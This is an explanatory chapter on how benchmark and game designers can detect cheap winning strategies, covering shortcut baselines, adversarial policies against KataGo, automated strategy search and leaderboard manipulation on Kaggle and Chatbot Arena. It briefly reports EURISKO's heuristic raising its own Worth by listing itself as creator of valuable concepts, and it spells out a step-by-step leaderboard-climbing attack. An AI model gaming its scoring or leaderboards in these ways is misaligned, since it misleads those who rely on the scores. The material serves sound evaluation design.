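An agent may need to see the current state without needing to remember what it saw earlier. A designer can check this by comparing agents with and without memory. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in 37 scenarios from popular team benchmarks, including maps from both versions of SMAC. Memory gave a reliable advantage in only 43 percent of the scenarios.

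They trained agents with and without memory in matched pairs, using the same algorithm, scenario and random seed within each pair, and subtracted the memoryless agent's score from the other's. They then used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, to check whether the typical difference was above zero. At the usual 5 percent threshold, four pairs can never give a significant result, and five can only do so if the agent with memory scores higher in every pair. A result that isn't significant may therefore only mean that there were too few runs.

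### Teammates who become predictable

Agents that train together can learn to predict each other's actions without observing the game. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, built a game in which four agents each choose an action, guess what the others will choose, and share a reward for accurate guesses. Agents with observations scored 9.6 to 10.0. "Blind" agents, which received no observations, not even the time step, scored 8.9 to 9.2 because the team had settled into simple habits.

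When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with players that followed fixed rules, every kind of team dropped to between 4.0 and 4.8. They then trained new agents alongside partners that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point. Agents with memory learned to predict these partners, but blind agents failed. The same learning method could use observations once the game required it.

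The researchers also found that blind agents earned nontrivial scores on some versions of MaBrax, an established benchmark in which separate agents control parts of one robot's body. A designer of a team game should therefore also test entrants with partners they didn't train with.

### Four frames from a four-hour video

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cambrian-S*, introduced VSI-Super, a benchmark for what they call "spatial supersensing". It is meant to test whether a model can build up and remember a picture of the spaces it sees in a long video. The benchmark has two tasks:

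- **Recall (VSR).** Annotators edit an out-of-place object, such as a teddy bear, into four frames of a tour of a building, and join the tour to others to make a video of 10 minutes to 4 hours. The model has to say in which order the object appeared in four places.
- **Counting (VSC).** The video joins tours of different rooms, and the model has to count all the objects of one kind, such as chairs, without counting any of them twice.

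The researchers had tested for shortcuts by giving a model no video, a single frame, or captions of 32 frames. These checks could have revealed little about VSR, which needs at least four frames. An hour of video has 3,600 frames even at one per second, so 32 evenly spaced frames would usually miss all four edits.

Later that month, Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing*, tried a simple baseline on VSR called NoSense. It uses SigLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, and works as follows:

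1. Take one frame per second and score each frame separately against the name of the inserted object.
2. Keep the four frames that match best, in the order they appeared.
3. Score each of these frames against descriptions of the object in each of the four places.
4. Choose the answer whose order of places gives the highest total.

NoSense discards the movement between frames, the room layout and all but four frames. It keeps the order of those four, which is all the question is about. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing among the four options would score 25%.

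| Entrant | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoSense | 98.3 | 98.3 | 96.7 |
| NoSense, using the whole question instead of the object's name | 90.0 | 81.7 | 75.0 |
| Cambrian-S, with its memory system | 45.0 | 41.7 | 40.0 |

NoSense also scored about 95 percent on the two-hour and four-hour videos. It is a cheap winning strategy when Cambrian-S is the reference entrant, because it scores far higher than Cambrian-S and its design gives it no way to remember a space.

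### Playing the same video twice

For the counting task, Udandarao and colleagues changed the test rather than the model. Cambrian-S counts by predicting each next frame and treating a large error as the start of a new scene. It counts the objects in each scene, clears its short-term memory, and then adds up the counts. This method works only if the video never returns to a room, which is true of all VSC videos.

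The altered test, VSC-Repeat, joins a 10-minute video to copies of itself. The number of different chairs stays the same, so the right answer does too. Cambrian-S's score fell from 42.0 percent to 3.6 with two extra copies and to 0 with five. Its scores on ordinary VSC videos of similar lengths didn't drop like this, so length wasn't the cause.

The counts are better evidence than the score's fall to zero, because the scoring rule gives no credit for an answer that is wrong by half or more and so doesn't separate a threefold overcount from a wild guess. Cambrian-S's counts rose almost in proportion to the number of copies, as you would expect if it counted every visit as a new room. The researchers didn't report this test for other models, which may not rely on the same shortcut.

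### The reply from the benchmark's authors

Udandarao and colleagues sent their findings to the Cambrian-S team before publication and printed the team's reply, dated 20 November 2025. The team called the experiments sound but disagreed that NoSense makes VSR unsuitable. They compared VSR to tests in which a language model must find a phrase hidden in a long document. Such tests are still useful for language models, they argued, even though a search tool would find the phrase at once. They also said they had assumed that a model would not know the question while watching, and admitted that their paper hadn't made this clear.

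NoSense uses the question to decide which frames to keep, whereas the Cambrian-S memory system chooses without it. But asking the question only at the end wouldn't stop NoSense from working. A four-hour video has 14,400 frames at one per second, and a program could easily store SigLIP's numerical summary of each one, then run the same search once it had the question and get the same answers. To prevent this, the rules would also have to limit memory.

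The team accepted the criticism about counting. They already knew that their method fails when scenes repeat. They had left repeated scenes out of VSC because including them makes a general solution much harder to find, but said the next version would probably need them.

### What to hide

The right information to withhold depends on what the designer says the test requires.

| Hidden from the entrant | What it still gets | What a high score suggests |
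|---|---|---|
| Observations | Time step and its own identity | A fixed schedule is enough |
| Observations and time step | Nothing | A simple habit is enough |
| Memory | The current observation | The past doesn't matter |
| Order of events | The same events, shuffled | The sequence doesn't matter |

Shuffling is not useful on a task like VSR, because the question is about order and any entrant should fall to chance without it. Keeping the order and removing something else is more informative. NoSense did this by processing each frame separately.

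The designer should train each restricted entrant for as long as the full one, with at least two learning algorithms, and then score both on new episodes. The designer should also replay any recorded sequence in episodes other than the one it came from. If a restricted entrant scores nearly as well as the full one, the test doesn't show that the full entrant uses the missing information.

### How much randomness to add

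In the game with twenty rooms, suppose each safe door is in its usual place 95 percent of the time. A player who follows a list of the usual doors then gets through all twenty rooms in 36 percent of games. If the safe doors are in their usual places 75 percent of the time, that falls to 0.3 percent. But if the player earns a point per room and carries on after a mistake, following the list still earns 95 or 75 percent of the points on average. That drops to 50 percent, the same as guessing, only when the safe door is equally likely to be in either place. The right amount of randomness therefore depends on the scoring rule as well as the game.

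The designer can start with a little randomness and increase it until the best open-loop player scores no better than the trivial entrants. The designer should also train a closed-loop player at each level, and stop if its score starts to fall sharply. The randomness has to affect which action is best. Randomly changing the colour of the doors, for example, would make every game look different, but the same list of moves would still work.

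The designer has to train a new open-loop player under the new rules to find out whether the randomness matters, because an old recording's failure shows only that one sequence no longer works. If the randomness does matter, the closed-loop player should do much better relative to the open-loop player than before. In Asterix, for example, DQN scored about half as much as the Brute without sticky actions and ten times as much with them.

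Ellis and colleagues also used a check that doesn't involve playing the game. They tried to predict trained QMIX agents' estimates of future reward, first with all the information about the battle and then with only the time step. Hiding the information raised the error by at most 7 percent of the average estimate on the SMAC maps they tested, and by at least 12 percent on the SMACv2 maps. This is weaker evidence than a failed open-loop player, because an agent can know roughly how well a battle is going without knowing what to do next.

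The designer can change a video or other recording in ways that leave the right answer the same, as VSC-Repeat does. Udandarao and colleagues also suggest returning to a room after a long delay or changing the playback speed. A model that counts chairs correctly should give the same number each time.

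## Searching by computer for the strongest cheap strategy

People thought of the silent agent, the constant answer and the fixed schedule of actions. A computer search can try thousands of strategies that nobody would think of, if a program can play the game or run the test without people. The designer still has to decide which strategies to include, how to score them, and how many simulations to run.

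### EURISKO and the trillion-credit fleet

On the July 4 weekend of 1981, players of Traveller, a futuristic war game, met in San Mateo, California, to decide a national champion. Each entrant designed a fleet costing at most a trillion imaginary credits and fought the other fleets with it. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, explains that designing one ship meant weighing some fifty factors, such as armour, fuel and engines, and that a fleet could have as many as 100 ships. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, by collins355, lists two other conditions, a limit of 200 pilots and a requirement that the fleet could refuel from gas giants.

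Douglas Lenat, an artificial intelligence researcher at Stanford University, won easily, although he had never played the game before the tournament. His fleet came from EURISKO, a program he had written to make discoveries in many fields. Lenat gave it descriptions of 146 concepts from the game, each with a "Worth" of up to 1,000. EURISKO designed fleets, simulated battles between them, analysed the results, adjusted the designs and tried again. The Worth of energy guns, for example, fell from 500 to 100 because ships could easily carry enough armour to stop them. It also turned the patterns it found into rules of thumb, or heuristics, such as that more armour is better, and used them to guide later designs.

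The program ran overnight in Lenat's office. In the morning he read the results, favored the ideas that looked promising and removed mistakes. This went on for weeks and covered about 10,000 simulated battles.

Most other entrants built fleets of about twenty agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Seventy-five were missile ships built cheaply from hollowed-out asteroids. In the first battle, EURISKO lost 50 ships and had 46 left, while its opponent lost 19 of its 20. Most opponents surrendered within minutes.

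The fleet also had a few small, unarmed ships that were almost impossible to hit. EURISKO had found their value by accident, when a lifeboat in a simulated battle survived round after round while the rest of its fleet sank. In case an opponent used such ships too, EURISKO designed another ship solely to destroy them.

### The rule changes and the second win

A draft of proposed changes to the tournament rules survives in a file dated 4 February 1982. Housman (1982), in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, notes that "Rocks" armed with nuclear missiles had won the first year's tournaments, and not the wedge-shaped warships that many people expected. The draft traces this to particular rules and proposes a repair for each:

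| Problem in the 1981 rules | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Missiles weighed nothing and launchers never ran out | Ten missiles per launcher, with any extra ones taking up weight |
| Enemy fire disabled a ship's main gun too quickly to justify its cost | Only 1 weapon hit in 20 affects the main gun |
| Some ships were statistically impossible to hit | A roll of 12 always hits a fighter |
| Some battles passed 400 turns without a result | Time limits, and a table for scoring damaged ships |

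The draft never mentions EURISKO. The link comes from Johnson, who reports that the organisers wanted the 1982 championship to turn out differently. Lenat told Johnson that they changed the rules significantly and announced the final version only a week or so before the tournament. He said that would have been too little time for the program to settle on a fleet in the first year. He may have known about some of the proposals months earlier, though, because the surviving copy of the draft is in a computer directory labelled with his initials. Many of the program's heuristics also applied under the new rules, and it won again. The organisers then said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, and he stopped competing.

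### How much did the program do?

Lenat gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the win and EURISKO about 40 percent, and wrote that neither could have won alone. In his account, the program produced all the innovative designs, while he recognised the importance of some of them and caught faulty rules that would have wasted a lot of time.

Contributors to an online discussion, *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, doubt that the program deserves even 40 percent of the credit. One points out that Lenat was trying to promote his software. Another suspects that the choice of fleets largely decides a battle, so anyone who could simulate enough battles would find a winning fleet. A third suggests that much of the benefit came from automating the dice rolls and bookkeeping. The other players may also have cared more about role-playing than about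 winning at any cost.

A fair test would give a much simpler search the same rules and the same 10,000 battles. If it found an equally strong fleet, EURISKO's heuristics probably added little. That result would be more worrying for a tournament designer, because it would mean that an entrant doesn't need an unusual program to find such a fleet.

Whether the fleet was a cheap winning strategy depends on what the tournament was meant to measure. It took little effort to use, since anyone could have copied the list of ships and entered it. If the organisers wanted to measure tactical skill in battle, the fleet qualified, because a newcomer won with it despite having very little of that skill. If they wanted to measure skill at designing fleets, Lenat and EURISKO had plenty between them, though someone who copied their list might have none.

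### A game with a dominant option

A designer can solve a small game completely by listing every strategy, calculating the score for every pairing in a table and comparing the rows. When the scores are too complicated to calculate, the designer can have programs play each other many times and fill the table with their win rates, as *Metagame Autobalancing for Competitive Multiplayer Games* (Hernandez, Gbadamosi and colleagues, 2020) describes. A table for twenty programs covers 190 pairings.

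Hernandez and colleagues illustrate their method with a rock-paper-scissors game whose payoffs the designer can set. In the version below, paper beats scissors. Each entry shows the points the first player gains and the opponent loses.

| First player | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| Scissors | −1 | −1 | 0 |

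Paper is dominant because it is the best choice against rock and against paper, and ties with rock as the best choice against scissors. If the number in bold is changed from 1 to −1, scissors beats paper. The entry for scissors against paper then becomes 1, because it describes the same match from the other side. This is the ordinary game, in which each option loses to one of the others and none is dominant.

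Changing the number to 0.5 would also remove the dominance, because rock would then do better than paper against scissors. But a player who always chose paper would still never lose, and a designer who checked only for dominance would miss this.

### Best responses and exploitability

Exploitability catches this problem. To calculate it for a strategy, find the best response to that strategy and see how much more the response earns than a player gets when both sides play perfectly. In symbols, the exploitability of a strategy *s* is

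max over *b* of *u*(*b*, *s*) − *v*,

where *u*(*b*, *s*) is the average score of *b* against *s*, and *v* is the score under perfect play by both sides. In rock-paper-scissors, *v* is 0 because the game treats both players alike. The table shows what happens to a player who always chooses paper as the designer lowers the number in bold.

| Paper's points against scissors | Is paper dominant? | Exploitability of always playing paper | Average score of paper against a random opponent |
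|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | No | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | No | 0 | 0.33 |
| −0.2 | No | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| −1 | No | 1 | 0 |

Paper scores −0.2 against an opponent who expects it and plays scissors. But it still scores above zero on average against someone who picks at random, so it could do very well in a tournament full of beginners. A designer therefore needs to test a suspected strategy both against its best response and against the players it will meet.

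A large game has too many possible responses to list, so researchers usually freeze one player and train another to beat it. The trained player may miss the best response, so its winnings give only a lower bound on the frozen player's exploitability, and failing to find a winning response doesn't prove that none exists.

On a fixed benchmark, the designer can search directly for the cheap strategy *x* with the highest score, *S*(*x*), and compare that score with the reference entrant's, *S*(*r*).

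### The attackers that beat KataGo

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained other programs to beat a fixed copy of it. These programs won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Equal players would each win about half, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 47 percentage points.

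The attacking programs were poor Go players, and human amateurs could beat them easily. Their most effective method was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of their groups, and then to surround the ring. KataGo didn't seem to detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Human experts learned to use the same method without a computer's help.

This is a weakness in KataGo rather than in Go, because a strategy that loses to amateurs can't be dominant. The attack also worked on some other strong Go programs, but they learned in similar ways and may share the same weakness. A designer who finds a strategy that beats one opponent should test it against very different kinds of opponents before changing the game's rules.

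Wins against KataGo would be a bad test of Go skill, because the attackers would score near the top despite having little of it. The opponent is part of this test, so weaknesses in KataGo's play are also flaws in the test.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three later defences: training KataGo on hand-made examples of the attack, training attackers and defenders against each other in repeated rounds, and using a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring trick. As with open-loop players, a repair needs testing against a newly trained attacker as well as the old one.

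### Restricted play

To find cheap strategies, the designer has to restrict the player, because an ordinary search for a best response may return an extremely skilled strategy, which is no cause for concern. *Evaluating Competitive Game Balance with Restricted Play* (Jaffe, Miller and colleagues, 2012) proposed a general method, which matches a player who must obey some restriction against an unrestricted one and measures how often the restricted player wins.

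Jaffe (2013), in *Understanding Game Balance with Quantitative Methods*, explains why forbidding a move and seeing how many more games the player loses is a better measure of the move's importance than counting how often players use it. In chess, players move their kings much less often than their knights, but being able to move the king is still important.

Two equally skilled players without restrictions can each expect to win 50 percent of their games, counting a draw as half a win. If one player is restricted and still wins nearly 50 percent, the restriction has barely hurt that player's results. If the restriction also leaves only a simple way of playing, the game probably has a cheap winning strategy.

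Jaffe's main example is Monsters Divided, a card game for teaching fractions. Each player has a red, a green and a blue monster card, each with a fraction on it, and power cards that add to a fraction or multiply it. The colours of the monsters decide whether the highest fraction, the lowest, or the one closest to a half wins the round. The game is small enough for a computer to work out perfect play for both a restricted player and the opponent. These are some of the results for different sets of power cards.

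| Power cards | Restriction on one player | Restricted player wins |
|---|---|---|
| +1/2 | Never plays the green monster | 13.5% |
| +1/2 | Never plays the blue monster | 7.4% |
| ×1/2 | Plays at random | 8.0% |
| ×2/3 | Never uses the power card on their own fraction | 47.4% |
| ×2/3 and ×4 | Looks only one move ahead | 3.4% |
| ×2/3 and +1/2 | Looks only one move ahead | 8.0% |

Giving up the green monster hurt a player less than giving up the blue one, so the designers judged green too weak. In the fourth row, never using the power card on their own fraction barely hurt a player, so that option was nearly useless. The designers thought 8.0 percent was too high for random play. They also thought 3.4 percent was too low for a player who looks only one move ahead, because they wanted children with a basic grasp of the rules to have a chance. They rejected about twenty sets of cards this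 way before choosing the last one in the table for testing with people.

The win rates are low partly because Jaffe assumes the opponent knows about the restriction and fully exploits it. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a player who must always choose rock never wins against such an opponent, but breaks even against one who plays at random. A low win rate in restricted play therefore shows that a good counter to the cheap strategy exists, but ordinary players may not know it.

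Only small games can be solved exactly. For larger ones, Jaffe suggests replacing the perfect players with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that chooses moves by simulating many games from the current position. The restricted and unrestricted players should use the same method and computing time, so that the restriction is the only difference.

### Setting a limit on cost

The designer can use the same idea to search for the best strategy under a limit on memory, computation, code length or the number of distinct actions.

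A limit on actions is the easiest to apply. The designer can allow only one button, then every pair of buttons, then every short sequence. Jaffe describes how Denzinger and colleagues searched games for short, powerful sequences of actions. In the football game FIFA, they found a way to score consistently from corner kicks.

The designer can represent memory with small machines that have a fixed number of internal states. In each state the machine plays one action, and the opponent's action determines the next state. With three possible actions and three possible observations, as in repeated rock-paper-scissors, there are 3^*m* × *m*^(3*m*) different machines with *m* states.

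| States | Possible machines | Time to try them all, at 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Instant |
| 2 | 576 | Under a second |
| 3 | 531,441 | 9 minutes |
| 4 | About 1.4 billion | 16 days |

The designer can therefore try every machine with up to three states and know which one scores best. With more than three states, the designer has to choose which machines to try.

A short program can examine millions of positions before each move, so the designer should limit computation as well as code length. The limit on computation could be a number of moves to look ahead or a fraction of a second per move. A single line of code can also call a large language model or load a table of answers, so the designer should count everything the entrant uses, apart from software that the test supplies to everybody. The Big Money strategy for Dominion would pass any reasonable limit, since it consists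 of three rules about what to buy.

Raising the limit gradually is better than choosing one value. The lowest limit at which a strategy matches the reference entrant shows how much computing it takes to win without the target ability. If a two-state machine can do it, the test has a serious flaw. If no strategy can do it until the limit approaches the amount of computing the reference entrant uses, the test may still have an exploit, but most entrants would save no computing by using it.

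### Evolving strategies

When there are too many strategies to list, an evolutionary search can look for good ones. It starts with a random set of strategies, scores each one, makes slightly altered copies of the best, and repeats. It needs only a score for each strategy, so it works even on games whose rules are too complicated to analyse.

Fontaine, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping Hearthstone Deck Spaces through MAP-Elites with Sliding Boundaries*, searched for strong decks in the online card game Hearthstone. A deck has 30 cards, and the game's first two sets of cards allow about 1.42 × 10^35 decks for each type of hero. The search made new decks by swapping cards at random. Half of the changes replaced one card, a quarter replaced two, and so on. A program then played 200 games with each deck.

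Fontaine and colleagues scored each deck by adding up the winner's remaining health over the 200 games, counting it as negative when the deck lost. This gives the search more information than the number of wins would, because a deck that loses every game narrowly scores higher than one that loses every game badly.

An ordinary evolutionary search tends to settle on one kind of strategy and miss the others. To avoid this, one card-game study sorted decks into a grid by the average cost of their cards and how much those costs varied, and kept the best deck in each cell. The grid grew from 4 cells to 400 during the search, which produced a varied set of decks that each did well for their kind.

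This method could be used to search for cheap strategies if one axis of the grid were the strategy's complexity. A single search would then give the designer the best score at each level of complexity and show whether simple strategies do as well as complicated ones. Fontaine and colleagues varied only the decks and not how they were played, so their search could find an overpowered set of cards but not a trick in how to use them. A designer has to decide in advance which parts of a strategy can change, and the search will find nothing outside them.

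### Spending a limited number of simulations

Chance affects most games, so the designer needs many simulations to measure even one strategy. Volz, Rudolph and Naujoks (2016), in *Demonstrating the Feasibility of Automatic Game Balancing*, worked out how many were needed for Top Trumps, in which players compare numbers on cards, such as the top speeds of cars. They first ruled out any deck with a dominant card, which takes no simulation. Then they simulated games between a player who knew all the cards and one who knew only the range of the numbers, to check that knowledge helped. They chose about 2,000 games per deck as the best compromise between accuracy and time. A thousand games by human testers would have been too few to tell the decks apart.

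*Where Does Balance Break?* (Mukai, Kato and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to use fewer simulations. Its program, BBExplorer, changes the numbers in a game, such as a character's speed or attack power, while the opponent stays the same. It looks for settings where the character's win rate reaches a chosen limit, usually 60 percent, beyond which the paper treats the game as unbalanced. At each step, it tries raising and lowering every number, plays a few games with each new setting, and then plays many more with the most promising one. The changes get smaller as the search continues.

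With five numbers to adjust, there are ten new settings to try at each step. In the strategy game Generals, BBExplorer played 20 games with each setting and then 200 with the best one, for a total of 400 games instead of the 2,000 needed to play 200 with all ten. The search found a setting at the limit from 50 percent of its starting points. The success rate was 7 percent for a version whose steps didn't shrink and 2 percent for random sampling.

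These successes are approximate. BBExplorer counted a setting as a success if its measured win rate was within one percentage point of the limit, but a win rate measured over 200 games is typically off by about 3.5 points. Mukai and colleagues replayed 15 of the successful settings for 5,000 games each. The new win rates were 1.4 points higher on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so most of the settings were probably more than one point from the limit. They were still close enough for a designer to see roughly where the game becomes unbalanced.

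BBExplorer doesn't look for new strategies, so a game could pass its test and still have a cheap winning strategy that the simulated players never use. But the same two stages would work in a search for strategies. A designer with 1,000 simple strategies to compare could play 20 games with each, then 2,000 with each of the best ten. That would take 40,000 games, compared with two million if the designer played 2,000 with every strategy.

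The second stage must use new games. Suppose all 1,000 strategies would win half their games in the long run. The best will probably win at least 17 of its first 20 games by luck. A designer who stopped there would report a win rate of at least 85 percent for a strategy whose true rate is 50 percent.

A search can also find a flaw in how it scores its own results. Lenat once noticed that a new EURISKO heuristic did nothing useful, yet its Worth kept rising because it searched for the concepts with the highest Worth and listed itself as their creator. Before accepting a winning strategy, a designer should watch it being played under the real rules, in case it exploits an error in the simulator.

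### The Halifax Hammer

Players can also search for strong strategies themselves once a game is popular enough. A Few Acres of Snow, published in 2011, is a two-player board game by Martin Wallace about the struggle between Britain and France for North America. Players build a deck of cards, and each new settlement adds a card, so a player who expands a lot may have trouble drawing soldiers when they need them.

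Players discovered a British strategy they called the Halifax Hammer. *Hammered in Halifax* (2013) describes it as settling Halifax early, then quickly besieging Louisbourg and Quebec. Capturing Quebec wins the game outright. A reader commenting on Grant (2022), *Video Review A Few Acres of Snow from Treefrog Games*, said players found the strategy because an online version let them play hundreds of games. Levy and Rosen (2013), in *Opposing Opinions*, suggest that testers missed it because neither the testers nor Wallace seemed to know deck-building games well.

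The strategy was hard to find, but once found it could easily be passed on as a printout. There Will Be Games' *Learning the Script* describes someone who brought one to a games night, hoping to try the strategy, but couldn't get the game's owner to play. The same article says the strategy takes great precision to carry out, so it may need more skill than the printout suggests.

Wallace agreed that the strategy was a problem. Hall (2012), in *A Few Acres of Snow*, quotes his notes to the second edition, where he accepts that it is "hard for the French to beat". Among other changes, the game's second-edition rules stop players from putting location cards in their reserve, where they would be out of the way, and let raids, a favourite French tactic, reach further. Rosen worried that these changes would weaken other parts of the game. Thrower, in *Hands in the Sea Review*, recalls Wallace declaring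 the game impossible to fix, which is hard to reconcile with the fix he published.

Some players dispute that the strategy always wins. A reader who commented on Hall's review had played about 100 games and found the two sides very balanced, because a French player can fight back with early attacks, raids and ambushes. None of these accounts gives win rates, so they can't settle the dispute, but restricted play could. The designer would make the British player follow the Halifax Hammer, train a French player to beat it, and count the wins under both editions of the rules. If the French player won about half the games, the strategy would be strong but beatable. If it kept losing after long training with several methods, the players who called the game broken would probably be right.

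## Testing the leaderboard as well as the test

A test can pass all of these checks and still have a cheap winning strategy in its rules for entry and ranking. An entrant may be able to climb the leaderboard without any more of the target ability by entering many times, publishing only its best result, or supplying its own opponents.

### Climbing without reading the questions

Kaggle and similar platforms host competitions in which the organiser publishes the questions and hides the answers. Teams submit answer sheets repeatedly, and the platform reports a score for each one. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that raises a team's score without anyone reading a question. A slightly stronger version, for *n* hidden yes/no answers, works as follows:

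1. Submit *k* answer sheets filled in at random, and note their scores.
2. Invert each sheet that scored below half by swapping "yes" and "no", so that 49.3 percent becomes 50.7.
3. Answer each question with the majority vote of the *k* sheets, and submit the result.

A random sheet gets half the answers right on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*), which is half a percentage point when *n* is 10,000. After the inversions, every sheet scores above half by the size of its original deviation. For a bell curve, the average size is about 0.80 standard deviations, or 0.40/√*n*, so each sheet is right on any one question with probability 1/2 + 0.40/√*n*.

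Across *k* sheets, the number of right votes on a question exceeds *k*/2 by 0.40*k*/√*n* on average, with a standard deviation of √*k*/2. The lead is therefore 0.80√(*k*/*n*) standard deviations. Near the middle of a bell curve, each standard deviation of lead adds about 0.40 to the probability that the majority is right. As long as *k* is much smaller than *n*, the final sheet scores about

1/2 + 0.32√(*k*/*n*).

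With 400 entries and 10,000 answers, the gain is 0.32 × 0.2, or 6.4 percentage points, so the leaderboard shows 56.4 percent. On fresh questions the same team scores 50 percent, because it has learned only about those 10,000 answers. Blum and Hardt's version discards the low-scoring sheets instead of inverting them, which would give about 54.5 percent here. They prove only that the gain grows at least in proportion to √(*k*/*n*).

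A score of 56.4 percent won't beat competent rivals, but a team with a real model can use the trick only on the questions where the model is unsure. If the model is only guessing on 2,000 of the 10,000 questions, 400 entries add about 2.8 percentage points to its leaderboard score.

Rounding the reported scores is a weak defence. Blum and Hardt's proof still holds if each score is off by up to 1/√*n*, which is one percentage point with 10,000 answers. If the organiser rounds to the nearest whole percent, about two-thirds of the random sheets get a reported score of 50 percent. An attacker who uses only the other third reaches 56.8 percent, slightly more than before, because the sheets near 50 percent mostly added noise.

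Kaggle has a better defence. It bases the final ranking on a separate set of answers that never affected the public scores. The public leaderboard can still mislead people until the competition ends, and a benchmark that stays open indefinitely has no final ranking.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose a rule called the Ladder, under which the organiser reports a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. In the version they tested, the margin is the standard error of the difference in score between the new submission and the previous best.

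Two random sheets disagree on about half the questions, so with 10,000 answers the margin is about 0.7 points. If the first sheet scores 50 percent, about 1 random sheet in 13 does well enough to get a new score. About 1 in 430 reaches the 51.4 percent needed for the next improvement, and about 1 in 90,000 reaches the 52.1 percent needed for the one after that. An attacker with 400 random sheets therefore learns very little.

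In a simulated attack on 4,000 answers, Kaggle's ordinary rule overstated the attacker's score more and more as entries accumulated. Under the Ladder, the error was no larger than what the best random answer sheet would gain by chance. The Ladder also had little effect on honest teams. When Blum and Hardt applied it to a real competition with 1,785 entries from 200 teams, the only changes in the top ten were among places five to eight.

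The guarantee in *The Ladder* applies to one account at a time, so the Ladder is weaker if a team can open several. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden answers needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### Private entries on Chatbot Arena

On many AI benchmarks the organiser runs the models, so a developer can't submit random answer sheets but may still be able to enter many versions of a model. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users see two anonymous answers to their prompt and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64 percent of the votes.

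*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested many versions privately and could choose to publish only the best. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting those on a separate leaderboard for vision models. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 versions then published one that ranked second.

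Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. To measure the advantage of testing several versions, they entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model. These scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The paper's simulations are less useful because the reported gains conflict. The summary gives a gain of about 100 points for testing 10 versions, while a later passage gives about 50 for testing 20.

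Arena replied that the simulations assumed an arbitrary spread between versions, and that any developer may test as many versions as Arena has capacity for. It estimated that luck would add about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is plausible, because a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high.

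Arena also pointed out, correctly, that the two copies' confidence intervals overlap. A gap of 17 points is ordinary noise when each score is uncertain by about 20. But developers exploit this noise when they test several versions and publish the one with the highest score.

New votes reduce the part of a score that came from luck. If a model keeps its 3,000 early votes and collects 3,000 more after its release, a lucky bonus of 11 points falls to about 5.5. New votes don't remove the gain from choosing the version that Arena's voters like best. Arena considers this selection a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. That is fair if the ranking is meant to measure how well a model pleases those voters, but many readers treat it as a measure of general ability. Meta had customised its second-placed version to appeal to human voters, and released a different model for download.

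### Arena's rules in 2026

In May 2025, the *Leaderboard Policy* of LMArena (the company's name at the time) labelled a score "provisional" only if the developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. The company's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a stricter rule from September 2025. Any model tested anonymously before its release now has a "preliminary" label until it has collected enough fresh votes.

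Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, keeps this label. It still lets developers test multiple versions, with no stated limit, and see the results privately. Arena's later, undated policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, does the same. If a model joins the leaderboard before its public release, the developer must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it differs.

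Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the score of every version tested and to limit how many could be tested at a time, for example to three. Neither rule appears in the 2026 policies. Arena also has a commercial interest in the matter, because it sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June.

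### Copies and luck

Developers can also gain by openly entering identical copies of a model. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can improve a developer's chance of first place when winning is realistic but not certain. Each copy gets its own votes, and so another chance to be lucky. When the paper was written, Arena's top model won only 58 percent of votes against the 20th-ranked model, so a little luck could move a model several places.

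One proposed solution is to make developers rank their own models. If the votes put two of a developer's models in the opposite order, both get the lower score. A developer that submits two copies of the same model then always gets, as its best score, the score of the copy it ranked first, so the second copy gives it no extra chance of a high score.

The leader's score tends to be too high even if everyone enters once, as with the best of many simulated strategies. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the excess by repeatedly drawing a random sample of the tasks and ranking the models again. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, two of the 173 models shared the lead with 79.2 percent, and the researchers attribute 0.9 points of that to luck. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Thirteen models, including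 the leaders, were too close to separate. A designer can run a simpler check by ranking the entrants on half the tasks and then scoring them on the other half.

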